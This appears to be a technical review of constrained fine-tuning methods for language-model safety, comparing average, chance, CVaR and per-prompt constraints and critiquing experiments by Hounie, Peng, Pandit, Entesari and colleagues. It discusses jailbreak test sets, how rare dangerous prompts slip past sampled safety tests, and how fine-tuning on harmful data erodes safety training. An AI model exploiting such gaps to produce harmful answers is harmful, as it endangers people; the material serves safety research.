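All these guarantees limit how often violations occur, as a chance constraint requires. According to Campi and Garatti, such constraints date back to work by Charnes and Cooper in the 1950s. A large enough sample gives a policy that satisfies the chance constraint with high probability, but the policy is often more conservative than necessary. If x is uniform in the one-variable example and violations may occur for 1 percent of x, the best choice is θ = 0.01. Solving the problem with 1,375 samples typically gives a θ of about 0.0007.

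A solver that works with the chance constraint directly uses the whole allowance and violates the limit where violations gain the most. In the two-group example, where 10 percent of prompts are hard, a 5 percent allowance lets an unrestricted policy ignore the limit on half of the hard prompts. The policy complies with 73 percent of requests in that half and 10 percent in the other. The share of violations has no useful gradient because it changes only when a prompt crosses its limit, so Entesari and Fazlyab train with a differentiable upper bound on it.

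*Worst‐Case Violation of Sampled Convex Programs for Optimization with Uncertainty* bounds the size of the violations that can occur when only sampled constraints are enforced. In the one-variable example, their size depends on how much probability lies near x = 0, and developers don't have the corresponding information about prompts.

Unlike a chance constraint, conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes the size of violations into account, by averaging over the worst share α of prompts:

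CVaR_α(g) = min over τ of { τ + (1/α)·E_x[ max(0, g(x, θ) − τ) ] }.

The minimizing τ is the cutoff above which the worst share of cases lies. Requiring CVaR_α(g) ≤ 0 is stricter than the chance constraint with the same α, because the average of the worst cases is never below their cutoff.

Suppose two policies exceed a limit of 0.1 on 4 percent of prompts and have an expected cost of 0.05 on the rest. On the violating prompts, the first policy has an expected cost of 0.11 and the second has an expected cost of 1. Both satisfy a chance constraint that allows violations on up to 5 percent of prompts. The average cost over the worst 5 percent of prompts is 0.098 for the first policy and 0.81 for the second, so only the first satisfies a CVaR limit of 0.1.

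But CVaR is still an average. The table shows how often the best unrestricted policy complies with hard requests as they become rarer, with the limit fixed at 0.1.

| Constraint | 10% of prompts hard | 1% hard | 0.1% hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| average over prompts | 37% | 73% | 73% |
| chance constraint, α = 5% | 73% on half, 10% on half | 73% | 73% |
| CVaR, α = 5% | 10% | 21% | 73% |
| each prompt | 10% | 10% | 10% |

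When more than 5 percent of prompts are hard, CVaR over the worst 5 percent has the same effect here as a limit on each prompt. When only 0.1 percent are hard, the worst 5 percent consists almost entirely of easy prompts, whose low constraint values offset the high ones. The same weakness appears in the multipliers. A CVaR constraint on the worst share α of prompts, with an overall multiplier λ, cannot give any prompt a multiplier density above λ/α, however hard that prompt's own limit is to meet. A smaller α raises this ceiling but leaves fewer sampled prompts in the worst share. With α = 0.1 percent and 1,000 samples, the estimate depends on a single prompt.

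### Prompts too rare to appear

A prompt with probability p is missing from a random sample of N prompts with probability (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN) when p is small. For p = 1/N this is about 37 percent. A prompt three times as common is missing about 5 percent of the time, and one a tenth as common is missing about 90 percent of the time. Random sampling will therefore probably miss any given prompt whose probability is much lower than 1/N.

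Dangerous prompts that are individually rare can together cause frequent harm. Suppose 1,000 such prompts each have a probability of one in 100 million, and the policy answers all of them in full. A sample of 10,000 training prompts has a 90 percent chance of containing none of them. If the policy is otherwise safe, it has a 99.7 percent chance of passing the 299-prompt test. A service that receives a million prompts a day would get about ten of the dangerous ones.

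Importance sampling draws prompts from another distribution q that favors the dangerous ones, and corrects for this by weighting each prompt by D(x)/q(x):

V(θ) = E_{x∼q}[ (D(x)/q(x))·1{ g(x, θ) > 0 } ].

The expression 1{…} is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The distribution q must give nonzero probability to every prompt that violates its limit. The ideal q draws only violating prompts, in proportion to their probability under D, but a developer would already have to know every violation to construct it.

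Sampling known risky topics separately can still help a great deal. If one prompt in 10,000 concerns poisons, an ordinary sample of 10,000 contains about one such prompt. If the developer instead draws 299 poison prompts and finds no violation, then at 95 percent confidence at most 1 percent of poison prompts violate the limit, which is at most one in a million of all prompts. This calculation requires knowing the topic's share of traffic and drawing poison prompts as real users send them. Prompts written by a red team don't qualify, because their wording follows the team's habits. The calculation also covers only the topics that somebody thought to sample.

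Training on an importance sample raises the same difficulty, because the constraints that matter depend on the solution. In the one-variable example, a distribution that draws only x = 0 gives the exact answer from one sample, but choosing it requires knowing where the dual measure lies. De Farias and Van Roy consider sampling from a substitute for their ideal distribution. If the ideal distribution gives violations at most C times as much weight as the substitute does, about C times as many samples are enough.

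The bound grows by a similar factor when the distribution of prompts changes after training. If no prompt becomes more than C times as common as it was under D, the violation probability is at most C·ε. With ε = 1 percent, C = 100 raises the bound to 100 percent, which makes it useless. No finite C exists if the new prompts include an attack string that had probability zero under D.

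## Experiments with a constraint on each training example

The theorems do not establish whether per-prompt constraints improve a real model after a few passes over its training data. Hounie and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning small language models on three tasks, and Boero and colleagues added an experiment with a classifier.

### Three tasks and four methods

| Task | Objective | Requirement for each example |
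|---|---|---|
| Safety | stay close to the reference model on benign prompts | a set refusal is likely on harmful prompts and unlikely on benign ones |
| Tool calling | stay close to a reference model trained to call functions | the correct behavior is likely and the wrong ones are very unlikely |
| Re-ranking | put short passages first | the right passage scores higher than every wrong one by a set lead |

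The safety task uses a Llama model with seven billion parameters. In the tool-calling task, two models, each with about a billion parameters, choose between calling a tool, asking for missing information, reporting that no suitable tool exists, and answering directly, which the benchmark counts as a hallucination. The re-ranking task uses ModernBERT, a text encoder. For each search query, it scores ten passages, only one of which is right.

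On each task, Hounie and colleagues compare four methods. The first adds the constraint function to the objective with a fixed weight. The second limits the function's average and adjusts a single multiplier. The third gives each example its own limit and multiplier and uses the augmented Lagrangian, and the fourth adds slack with a quadratic penalty.

The extra multipliers add almost no computation, because training already computes the violations needed to update them. In re-ranking, a pass over the data took 910 seconds with per-example constraints and 939 seconds with an average constraint, a difference well within the variation between passes. All experiments fit on a quarter of one NVIDIA B200 graphics processor.

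### Refusing harmful prompts

The harmful prompts come from BeaverTails, a collection of prompts and responses that crowdworkers labeled for safety. Hounie and colleagues kept only items that at least three workers had labeled unanimously, and drew 4,200 from each of the three most frequent categories: violence, financial and property crime, and privacy violation. They held out 600 of these for testing. The benign prompts are 1,000 instructions with long answers from the Alpaca dataset.

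The constraints apply to the refusal text's average log-probability per token. On benign prompts this value must be at most −2, or a typical token probability of 14 percent. On harmful prompts the required minimum ranged from −0.32 to −0.08, or 73 to 92 percent per token. A ten-token refusal at exactly −0.08 has a total probability of 45 percent, so a model can meet even the strictest limit and still write something else more than half the time, though that may be a refusal in other words.

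After training, the models answered the held-out harmful prompts, and a response counted as a refusal if it began with one of a few phrases such as "I cannot". A cost model also evaluated responses to a second set of prompts, from PKU-SafeRLHF. To measure helpfulness, GPT-5.1 compared each model's answers to ordinary instructions with the reference model's, with a correction for length. A win rate of 50 percent means the model and the reference model did equally well in this comparison.

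| Method | Refusals of harmful prompts | Harmless responses, second set | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference model | 0.0% | 29.9% | 50.0% | 0 |
| average limit −0.32 | 39.7% | 56.8% | 49.6% | 0.34 |
| average limit −0.28 | 70.0% | 88.0% | 44.2% | 0.41 |
| average limit −0.24 | 100.0% | 96.4% | 41.2% | 0.17 |
| limit on each prompt | 99.8% | 96.6% | 45.0% | 0.15 |
| each prompt, slack price 20u² | 73.0% | 76.6% | 46.8% | 0.10 |
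| each prompt, slack price 10u² | 49.3% | 61.2% | 48.4% | 0.09 |
| each prompt, slack price 5u² | 21.0% | 45.8% | 49.9% | 0.09 |

With per-prompt limits, the model refused all but about one of the 600 harmful prompts. The model trained with the strictest average limit in the table did equally well on safety, but its win rate on AlpacaEval, the helpfulness test, was 3.8 points lower. That gap is modest, about one and a half standard errors if each of the 805 comparisons were a plain win or loss. SafeDPO, a preference-training baseline, did far worse than either. At its safest setting, it refused 74.7 percent of harmful prompts and had a win rate of 15.7 percent.

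Hounie and colleagues attribute the average constraint's lower win rate to a much larger KL divergence from the reference model. Their main text gives a divergence of 5 ± 1 for the average limit of −0.24 and 0.2 ± 0.08 for per-prompt limits, but the appendix, the source of the table above, gives 0.17 and 0.15. If ± means a standard deviation, the two sets of figures can't describe the same runs, because a handful of runs with a mean of 5 and a deviation of 1 can't include one at 0.17. The harmlessness scores also differ between the two sources. The main text gives 78 ± 30 percent for the average limit and 96 ± 2 percent for per-prompt limits. If those figures are right, the main advantage of per-prompt limits is that they work in every run, which would matter more to a developer than a few points of win rate. The appendix figures don't support this, and they also show the divergence falling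 from 0.41 to 0.17 when the average limit gets stricter, which is odd.

Slack moved the model back toward the reference model, as intended. A smaller penalty on slack raised the win rate to 49.9 percent, but the model then refused only about a fifth of harmful prompts. Whether slack is a better compromise than a looser average limit depends on the test. With a slack penalty of 20u², the model refused slightly more of the BeaverTails prompts than with an average limit of −0.28, and had a higher win rate. On the second set of prompts, though, 88.0 percent of responses were harmless with the average limit, compared with 76.6 percent with slack.

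Hounie and colleagues constrain refusals on benign prompts but don't report how often the trained models refuse them, so the experiment gives little evidence about excessive caution. The win rate is an indirect check, since a refused instruction normally loses the comparison. The Alpaca instructions are also easy to tell apart from requests for help with a crime, so the two kinds of constraint rarely conflict. A harder test would use pairs of benign and harmful prompts that look alike, where theory predicts a conflict.

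### The worst 5 percent

The main evidence for per-example constraints concerns the tail. Hounie and colleagues compute the CVaR of the constraint values on test examples, the mean over the worst 5 percent:

| Method | Safety | Tool calling | Re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed penalty | 0.32 | 16 | 105 |
| average constraint | 0.31 | 18 | 120 |
| constraint on each example | 0.09 | 9.4 | 2.4 |

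Per-example constraints give the smallest tail on all three tasks, by more than the variation between runs. But the safety column probably compares them with a weak baseline. Its average-constraint run has a mean objective of 0.38, close to the 0.37 reported in the main text for the loosest average limit, −0.32. In the appendix, the model trained with that limit refuses only 39.7 percent of harmful prompts. A limit of −0.24, at which the model refused all of them, would be a fairer comparison, but the paper reports no tail figure for it.

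The re-ranking tail figures for the per-example and average runs are on different scales. A re-ranker's scores have no fixed unit, so multiplying them all by 50 leaves every ranking unchanged but makes each wrong order appear 50 times as bad. The per-example runs required a lead of 1 or 3 points, while the average runs required an average lead of 50 to 100, which pushes the scores apart. Part of the gap between 2.4 and 120 therefore comes from the choice of limits.

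The re-ranking results for per-example constraints are also inconsistent. The summary lists a tail of 2.4 and an objective of 8.2, but the detailed results for a lead of 3 list 1.5 and 1.3, and an ablation with apparently the same settings lists a tail of 2.5. These discrepancies don't change the order of the methods. The paper's figures don't support its claim that per-example constraints also achieve a better average objective in tool calling. The objective, where lower is better, is 7.5 ± 0.5 for per-example constraints and 7 ± 1 for the average constraint, a difference too small to favor either.

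### Credit for easy examples

Rankings don't depend on the scale of the scores, so they allow a fairer comparison. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average over queries of a score that is 1 if the right passage comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The other aim is to keep the top three passages short.

| Method | MRR | Average length of top three, in tokens | CVaR of constraint |
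|---|---|---|---|
| trained for relevance only | 0.740 | 73.6 | not given |
| fixed penalty, weight 0.1 | 0.394 | 43.5 | 224 |
| fixed penalty, weight 1 | 0.594 | 62.2 | 112 |
| fixed penalty, weight 10 | 0.619 | 71.5 | 21 |
| average lead of 50 | 0.505 | 44.8 | 112 |
| average lead of 90 | 0.638 | 56.5 | 119 |
| average lead of 100 | 0.637 | 64.2 | 145 |
| lead of 1 on each example | 0.727 | 62.1 | 0.7 |
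| lead of 3 on each example | 0.743 | 67.0 | 1.5 |
| lead of 3, slack price u² | 0.678 | 56.1 | 1.0 |

At about 56 tokens, per-example constraints with slack reach an MRR of 0.678, well above the 0.638 reached with the average constraint. Requiring a lead of 3 on each example shortens the passages by about 9 percent while matching the relevance of the model trained for relevance alone, a result that no average limit or fixed weight comes close to.

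Average constraints do much worse here than in the safety task, probably because easy examples can offset larger violations on hard ones. On harmful prompts, the constrained quantity is the negative log-probability of the refusal, which can't fall below zero. Under a log-probability limit of −0.24, a prompt that the model always refuses has only 0.24 to spare, and Markov's inequality allows at most 24 percent of prompts to have a value of 1 or more. The re-ranking constraint has no such lower bound, so a query with a lead of 300 points can make up for several on which the wrong passage wins. When the required average lead was 100, the mean constraint value was −155, far on the safe side, but the worst 5 percent averaged +145. This is the safety compensation that Peng and colleagues warn about. Requiring a larger average lead didn't fix it, because that only produced larger leads on easy queries.

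The linear penalty also keeps rewarding a larger lead after the requirement has been met, because it adds the constraint function itself where an exact penalty would use the hinge. In Hounie and colleagues' own results, the tail shrinks from 224 to 21 as the weight rises from 0.1 to 10, which contradicts their claim that larger weights leave it largely unchanged. Relevance also improves, but length rises from 43.5 to 71.5 tokens, almost that of the model that ignores length, and the MRR is still only 0.619. The experiment therefore counts against a linear penalty with a fixed weight, but it doesn't test exact penalties.

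In the safety task, the penalty had a fixed weight of 5 for both benign and harmful prompts. It pushed the log-probability of refusals on benign prompts far below the limit, because log-probability can fall without bound, and it pushed too little on harmful prompts. A hinge penalty would have stopped pushing refusals on benign prompts down once they reached the limit. The model trained with the fixed weight had a KL divergence of 1.9, and 71 percent of its responses to the second set of prompts were harmless.

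In tool calling, too, one side of the problem has no lower bound, because the log-probability of a wrong behavior can fall indefinitely. The training data contain 4,500 examples in which the model should call a tool, 3,000 in which it should ask a follow-up question, and 3,000 in which it should report that it is unable to help. With the average constraint, Llama-3.2-1B had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 87.1 on "unable" cases but 60.2 on follow-up questions, and the follow-up score varied by 12 points between runs. With per-example constraints, the scores were 79.1 and 77.2. On the other model, xLAM-2-1b, per-example constraints raised the follow-up score from 75.8 to 80.9 and barely lowered the other scores.

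Per-example constraints were not the best method on every measure. On the Llama model, contrastive preference optimization (CPO), which combines a preference loss with a fixed reward for the correct response, had the highest average F1, 80.1 compared with 78.5 for per-example constraints. The benchmark only checks which of four prepared answers a model assigns the highest probability to, so it doesn't measure what the model would write on its own.

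### What the multipliers add to the quadratic penalty

The settings of the safety experiment suggest that the quadratic penalty in the augmented Lagrangian supplied most of the weight on violated constraints. In each training step, the constraint on prompt i has the weight max(0, λᵢ + 2α·g), where λᵢ is the prompt's multiplier and g is the amount by which it exceeds its limit. Hounie and colleagues set α to 1,000 and the multiplier's step size to 1, and passed over the data ten times. If a prompt exceeds its limit by the same amount v at every visit, its multiplier is 10v after ten visits, while the quadratic term contributes 2,000v. The multiplier is the larger term only when the remaining violation is very small. For example, if a violation of 3 at the first visit raises the multiplier to 3, the quadratic term is still larger for any violation above 0.0015.

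The runs with slack effectively use a quadratic penalty, because penalizing the slack u by βu² is equivalent to adding the penalty β·max(0, g)², just as a linear penalty on slack is equivalent to a hinge penalty. The last four rows of the safety table therefore resemble a series of quadratic penalties with weights of about 1,000, 20, 10 and 5. The refusal rate falls with the weight, from 99.8 to 73.0, 49.3 and 21.0 percent.

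An ablation on re-ranking supports the same conclusion. With a lead of 3 on each example and α = 1, the augmented Lagrangian reached an MRR of 0.743 and had a tail of 2.5, while the ordinary Lagrangian reached an MRR of 0.711 at best and had a tail of 3.5. The ordinary Lagrangian was also much more sensitive to the step size of the multipliers. Its MRR fell from 0.711 at a step size of 1 to 0.488 at 0.001, whereas the augmented version stayed between 0.724 and 0.743 for step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1. With a step size of 0.001 and ten passes, a multiplier can't grow beyond a hundredth of the largest violation, so enforcement of the constraints depends almost entirely on the quadratic term. Larger step sizes, up to 0.1, let the multipliers grow more but added at most about 0.02 to the augmented version's MRR.

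This helps when fine-tuning on a stream of new prompts, where stored multipliers can't build up. But α then matters more than it should in theory. Hounie and colleagues found that its value makes little difference, based mainly on the MRR, which hardly changed for α between 1 and 1,000. Over the same range, however, the average length of the top three passages rose from 67.0 to 73.3 tokens. The model trained for relevance alone averaged 73.6, so nearly all of the gain in the objective is gone at α = 1,000. A large α doesn't alter the ideal solution, but in ten passes through the data it can leave the objective with very little influence on training. The safety runs also used α = 1,000, and the paper reports no runs with smaller values for comparison.

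Ramirez and colleagues compared the two routes directly on CIFAR10 images. They prove that their resilient method solves the same problem as minimizing the squared hinge, but in practice the results differed. With a limit that requires a probability of at least 60 percent for the correct class, they got:

| Method | Test accuracy | Largest test loss |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 93.2% | 12.8 |
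| multipliers with slack | 91.7% | 14.1 |
| squared hinge | 88.1% | 8.8 |

The squared hinge penalty gave the best worst-case result but the lowest accuracy. It caused numerical problems, so the researchers trained it with a step size ten times smaller, which may account for some of the difference. They prefer multipliers because of how training behaves with them, but this comparison favors the penalty if the worst case matters most.

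### A common source and a rare one

Boero and colleagues tested their theory on FLORA-Bench, a benchmark for predicting whether a group of cooperating AI agents will solve a coding problem. Each input is a problem and a graph of the agents, with their prompts and the order in which they pass on information. The predictor is a graph neural network combined with a model that encodes sentences, so the experiment doesn't involve fine-tuning a language model to write text. The problems come from MBPP and HumanEval, with far fewer training examples from HumanEval.

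The objective is the average loss, and the constraint caps the loss on each example. In ten runs with different random seeds, nearly all test examples ended with a loss below 1.5, meaning the predictor gave the correct answer a probability of at least 22 percent. Ordinary training had lower losses on examples it already got right, but its highest losses were much higher.

Capping the multipliers at 1 had this effect, compared with ordinary training:

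| Source | Change in loss | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (rare) | −11.2% | +10.0% |
| MBPP (common) | +41.1% | −0.7% |

These are relative changes, so an accuracy of 60 percent would become 66 percent. On MBPP, the loss rose sharply with almost no drop in accuracy because the predictor became less confident about answers it still got right. This is acceptable for someone who needs only a yes or no, but worse for a user who relies on the probabilities, for instance to decide which of several promising groups of agents to run first.

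The HumanEval examples also ended up with larger multipliers. Boero and colleagues take this as support for their theory, in which rarely sampled examples need larger multipliers. Difficulty would also explain the larger multipliers, since ordinary training already had higher losses on HumanEval, and hard examples get large multipliers however common they are. Separating the two explanations would require varying the share of HumanEval problems while keeping the problems the same. The experiments also lack a comparison with a separate average constraint for each source, which needs only two multipliers and might remove most of the imbalance when the developer knows where each example comes from.

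### Gains that stay in the training set

Hounie and colleagues report two failures. In early experiments, they trained a Llama model with seven billion parameters on PKU-SafeRLHF-30k, the dataset released with Safe RLHF. Per-prompt constraints changed the distribution of losses on the training prompts, but on test prompts the distribution was almost identical with and without the constraints. This is consistent with the theory, because its bounds on violations on unseen prompts are loose for a network that can memorize its training prompts.

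After this failure, the researchers built the filtered BeaverTails set, on which the method works. The success therefore comes from unusually favorable data, with labels that every worker agreed on, three broad and frequent kinds of harm, and test prompts from the same three categories. When models trained on the new data were tested on PKU-SafeRLHF, 96.6 percent of their responses were harmless, so the trained refusals do carry over to somewhat different prompts. It remains unclear whether training with per-prompt constraints works with the noisier labels that most developers have, and which of the changes in the data made the method work.

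The second failure involved preference data. On a cleaned version of the Intel Orca pairs, a Llama 2 model trained with per-example constraints ranked 5 percent more training pairs correctly than one trained with SimPO, a preference-training method that needs no reference model. On test pairs, both methods ranked the same number correctly. The distribution of the test results still differed, as it did for Ramirez and colleagues on the same dataset. Improving the tail of the constrained quantity doesn't necessarily produce more correct rankings, because most pairs in the tail can improve a good deal and still be ranked incorrectly.

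No independent replication of these experiments appears to have come out by early December 2026. Hounie and Ribeiro co-wrote all three studies that use a multiplier for each example, so the evidence comes largely from one group of collaborators. Other work on constrained fine-tuning has kept to the standard approach of limiting the average cost. For example, *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) tests its algorithm on language-model safety with such a limit and a single multiplier, capped at a fixed maximum.

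## Fine-tuning experiments with hinge penalties and chance constraints

A method can be stricter than an average constraint without storing a multiplier for every example, either by penalizing violations with a hinge or by limiting the share of examples on which the model gets worse. Three studies have tested such methods on language models. The methods measure violations at different points, so some protect a single prompt much better than others.

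### A hinge on each response

Peng and colleagues posted their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), in October 2024 and revised the paper in February 2025. They describe the constraint as one on every prompt, but the hinge applies to each response. The penalty is

λ·E_x[ E_y[ max(0, c(x, y)) ] ],

with the signed costs of Safe RLHF. A very safe response earns no credit that could make up for an unsafe one, even to the same prompt. Each round of training has three steps:

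1. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the responses.
2. The code separates the responses with a cost of at most zero from the others. For the safe responses, the update follows the reward alone. For the unsafe ones, it follows the reward minus λ times the cost, divided by 1 + λ.
3. The weight λ rises by a step size times the average hinge in the batch, until it reaches a cap.

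Unlike a multiplier, λ never falls. It has a floor of 1 and is capped at 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for Llama 3.2-3B. Without the cap, λ would grow forever, because a language model's average hinge never quite reaches zero. If Alpaca's average cost stayed at its initial 6.24, λ would hit its cap within 23 updates, and from then on RePO would be a fixed penalty on each response.

Safe RLHF divides the whole update by 1 + λ, so a large multiplier weakens the reward on every prompt. RePO avoids this for safe responses, but its update isn't quite the gradient of the hinge penalty. RePO compares each response's cost with the cost predicted by a critic network. If an unsafe response has a cost of 5 and the critic predicted 10, the cost term makes that response more probable. Under a true hinge penalty, this comparison would raise the probability of safe responses most, but RePO doesn't use their costs.

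Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, which trains on preference pairs first for helpfulness and then for safety. The cost model that guided training also scored responses to held-out prompts from the Safe RLHF dataset. GPT-4o judged the safety of responses to about 500 prompts, most from other collections.

| Starting model | Method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
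|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | none | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
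| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

On Alpaca, Safe RLHF and RePO have similar average costs, but 9.4 percent of responses are unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with 3.9 percent under RePO. The gap also appeared during training. Peng and colleagues chose sets of prompts on which Alpaca's average cost started above, near or below zero, and trained five times on each. In the last steps, a few responses in each batch of 128 were unsafe under RePO, compared with about a third under Safe RLHF.

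Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of the hinge itself, but other settings differed too. For Alpaca, the baseline is a model Dai and colleagues had already released. For Llama, Peng and colleagues trained both versions, but RePO's learning rate was 2.5 times as high. They multiplied RePO's reward term by 0.05 and left its cost term unchanged, and they list no such factor for Safe RLHF. Even at λ = 1, RePO therefore weights cost 20 times as heavily as reward on unsafe responses.

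Safe RLHF with a stricter limit on average cost would have been a useful baseline. Its average cost on Llama is −6.92, far below the limit of zero, and its multiplier shrinks when the average is below the limit. The table therefore doesn't show what a limit of −12 would have achieved.

### A hinge on the batch average

Certifiable Safe RLHF, which Pandit and colleagues introduced in October 2025 and later revised, changes the cost model and the penalty. They train the cost model on absolute labels, without comparisons between responses. The dataset contains about 3,680 prompts with responses, 2,500 of them for training. Annotators marked a response as unsafe if it could help someone do harm, whatever the user's stated purpose.

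Pandit and colleagues show with a small calculation how comparisons can distort a cost model. Suppose a harmless response is repeatedly ranked below an even safer one whose cost is −0.9. The ranking term in the training loss raises the harmless response's cost, while its safety label lowers it. With two comparisons for every label, the loss is lowest when the harmless response's cost is about 0.1, which is on the unsafe side of zero.

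Pandit and colleagues also trained their cost model on the Safe RLHF data and tested it on 1,000 held-out examples. It correctly labeled 444 of 466 safe responses and 526 of 534 unsafe ones. By their count, the Safe RLHF cost model correctly labeled all the unsafe responses but only 44 of the safe ones. That is hard to reconcile with the 84.5 to 95.6 percent accuracy that Dai and colleagues measured. A badly placed cutoff might explain the discrepancy, since Safe RLHF costs can be positive or negative, while the example costs that Pandit and colleagues list are all between 0 and 1.

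For the policy, they replace the adjustable multiplier with a fixed weight of 20 on the hinge of the batch's average cost. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, their theorem limits the violation to 0.05. But the training settings clip scores only at 50, and with a reward bound of 50 the theorem allows a violation of 2.5, even though the cost can never exceed 1. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best policy for the penalized objective.

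The word "certifiable" therefore overstates the theorem's guarantee. Pandit and colleagues themselves state that the method enforces safety in expectation, not for each sample.

Single responses have a guarantee when the model generates several candidates and a rule picks the one with the highest reward after subtracting λ·max(0, c − d), where c is the cost model's score and d is the limit. If at least one candidate is within the limit and rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the chosen response exceeds the limit by at most R_max/λ. This bound applies to the cost model's score, which may be wrong. With ten candidates for each of 80 prompts, a human judge found 76 of the chosen responses safe, compared with 49 when the candidates came from Safe RLHF.

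### An inactive hinge

Pandit and colleagues list the limit d as −0.4 and −0.5, but the cost is a probability between 0 and 1. Their formula penalizes the average cost minus d, which is always positive at these settings. The hinge is therefore always active, and the method reduces to a linear penalty with a weight of 20.

The minus sign may instead follow the convention of Safe RLHF, which adds d to the average. The limit would then be 0.4 or 0.5, so a batch in which 40 percent of responses are certainly harmful and the rest harmless would incur no penalty.

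The results of an experiment with other weights fit the linear penalty better than a hinge on a loose average limit. At a weight of 30, every response scored as safe, including responses to jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), but many became much less helpful. The hinge should have had no further effect once the average met the limit, whatever the weight. When the weight varied between 3 and 10, only about half of the jailbreak responses scored as safe. The weight therefore needs tuning, and Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that the right value depends on the task.

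Their most informative experiment changes the cost model and the penalty separately. People and WildGuard, an outside safety classifier, judged the responses to 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public collection of jailbreak tests:

| Cost model | Training method | Safe, by people | Safe and helpful, by people | Safe, by WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | adjustable multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
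| Safe RLHF | fixed hinge penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| new | adjustable multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| new | fixed hinge penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

Changing the penalty alone adds 10.5 points to the share of responses that people judged safe, and changing the cost model alone adds 14. Changing both adds 34.5, which is 10 more than the sum of the separate gains. Part of that extra gain may come from the strength of the penalty. The new cost model produces small values, so an adjustable multiplier grows slowly. With the first-round settings of Safe RLHF, a constant violation of 0.5 would take about 190 updates to raise the multiplier from 1 to 20. A run with a linear penalty of weight 20 would show whether the hinge contributes anything.

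The gain on JailbreakBench is large, but smaller than the paper's fivefold headline figure. That figure comes from 120 other jailbreak prompts, on which the new cost model scored 106 responses from the new method as safe and 22 from Safe RLHF. The same cost model had guided the new method's training, so JailbreakBench with human judges is a fairer test, although 200 of the prompts in the cost model's dataset follow a similar design.

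The improvement on JailbreakBench was also uneven. Harmful responses about malware fell from 12 of 20 to 2, but those about economic harm stayed at 2 of 20.

### Whether stricter enforcement is brittle

Pandit and colleagues defend the average limit by arguing that controlling the worst response to each prompt would make optimization brittle. This concern is reasonable because the cost model makes errors, and a strict limit would force the policy to avoid any harmless response that the cost model scores as harmful.

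The RePO results count against the objection in its general form. RePO penalizes each unsafe response, and it improved safety on both starting models without lowering their average reward. But it averages the hinges of the responses it samples rather than controlling the worst possible response, so a harmful response with a probability of one in a million has almost no effect on training. The selection rule of Pandit and colleagues also penalizes each candidate separately, and it shows no sign of the brittleness they expect.

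Hounie and colleagues went further by giving every training example its own limit, and their models kept most of their helpfulness. Their early attempt on noisier safety data failed to generalize. In image experiments by Ramirez and colleagues, strict limits raised the largest test loss and slack lowered it, which supports the objection more strongly. Strict limits on single examples can therefore do harm, but slack can remedy this without going back to a limit on the average.

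### A chance constraint on lost safety

Entesari and Fazlyab (September 2026) address a different risk. A model that has already had safety training can lose some of it when developers fine-tune it for a new task, especially if the new data contain harmful examples. Their constraint uses a fixed dataset of prompts x with safe responses y. The degradation on one example is

Δ = log π_ref(y | x) − log π_θ(y | x),

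where π_ref is the model before the new fine-tuning. At most a share α = 5 percent of examples may have a degradation above τ = 0.1, which means that the stored response has become about 10 percent less probable.

Training replaces the share of violations with an upper bound. Each example contributes max(0, 1 + β(Δ − τ)), which is at least 1 whenever Δ exceeds τ. If the average contribution is at most α, then so is the share of violations. The bound has a kink where it reaches zero but is otherwise smooth. With the chosen value β = 10, the contribution is simply max(0, 10Δ), and the constraint becomes

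average of max(0, Δ) ≤ 0.005.

The method therefore limits an averaged hinge, which is stricter than the chance constraint because larger degradations count for more. The average reaches its limit of 0.005 if 5 percent of examples have a degradation of 0.1, or if only 0.5 percent have a degradation of 1. Setting the cutoff in the CVaR formula to zero shows that the worst 5 percent of degradations average at most 0.005/0.05 = 0.1.

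The algorithm enforces this by correcting the gradient at every step. Let L be the loss on the new task and G the average contribution minus α, so that the constraint reads G ≤ 0. The code looks for the direction closest to the ordinary step −∇L that keeps G under control:

direction = −∇L − λ∇G, with λ = max( 0, (κG − ∇G·∇L)/‖∇G‖² ).

The constant κ is 1 divided by the learning rate, which makes a linear estimate of G after the step at most zero. Suppose G is zero, the ordinary step would raise it at a rate of 2, and ‖∇G‖² = 4. Then λ = 0.5, and the correction lowers G at a rate of 0.5 · 4 = 2, which cancels the increase.

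The code computes λ afresh each time, so no multiplier has to build up first. But the correction gives the same weight to every example with a positive degradation, including the worst one. The guarantee that training stays within the constraint also requires exact values of G and its gradient, but the experiments estimate them from ten safety examples per step.

### Results under harmful fine-tuning

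Entesari and Fazlyab tested three models. They first trained each on 5,000 safe responses and then on 1,000 examples for a task, half of which they replaced with harmful material. The tasks were classifying the sentiment of a text (SST-2), sorting news by topic (AG News) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). A classifier then checked the models' responses to 700 harmful prompts. The table compares the model before task training with the model after ordinary training and after constrained training, averaged over three runs.

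| Model and task | Harmful responses: before / ordinary / constrained | Task accuracy: before / ordinary / constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B, SST-2 | 35.0% / 54.6% / 34.0% | 94.0% / 97.3% / 95.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B, AG News | 35.0% / 54.5% / 34.0% | 89.0% / 89.0% / 92.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B, GSM8K | 35.0% / 63.7% / 36.0% | 17.0% / 63.3% / 26.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, SST-2 | 54.6% / 67.0% / 53.9% | 98.0% / 98.0% / 95.7% |
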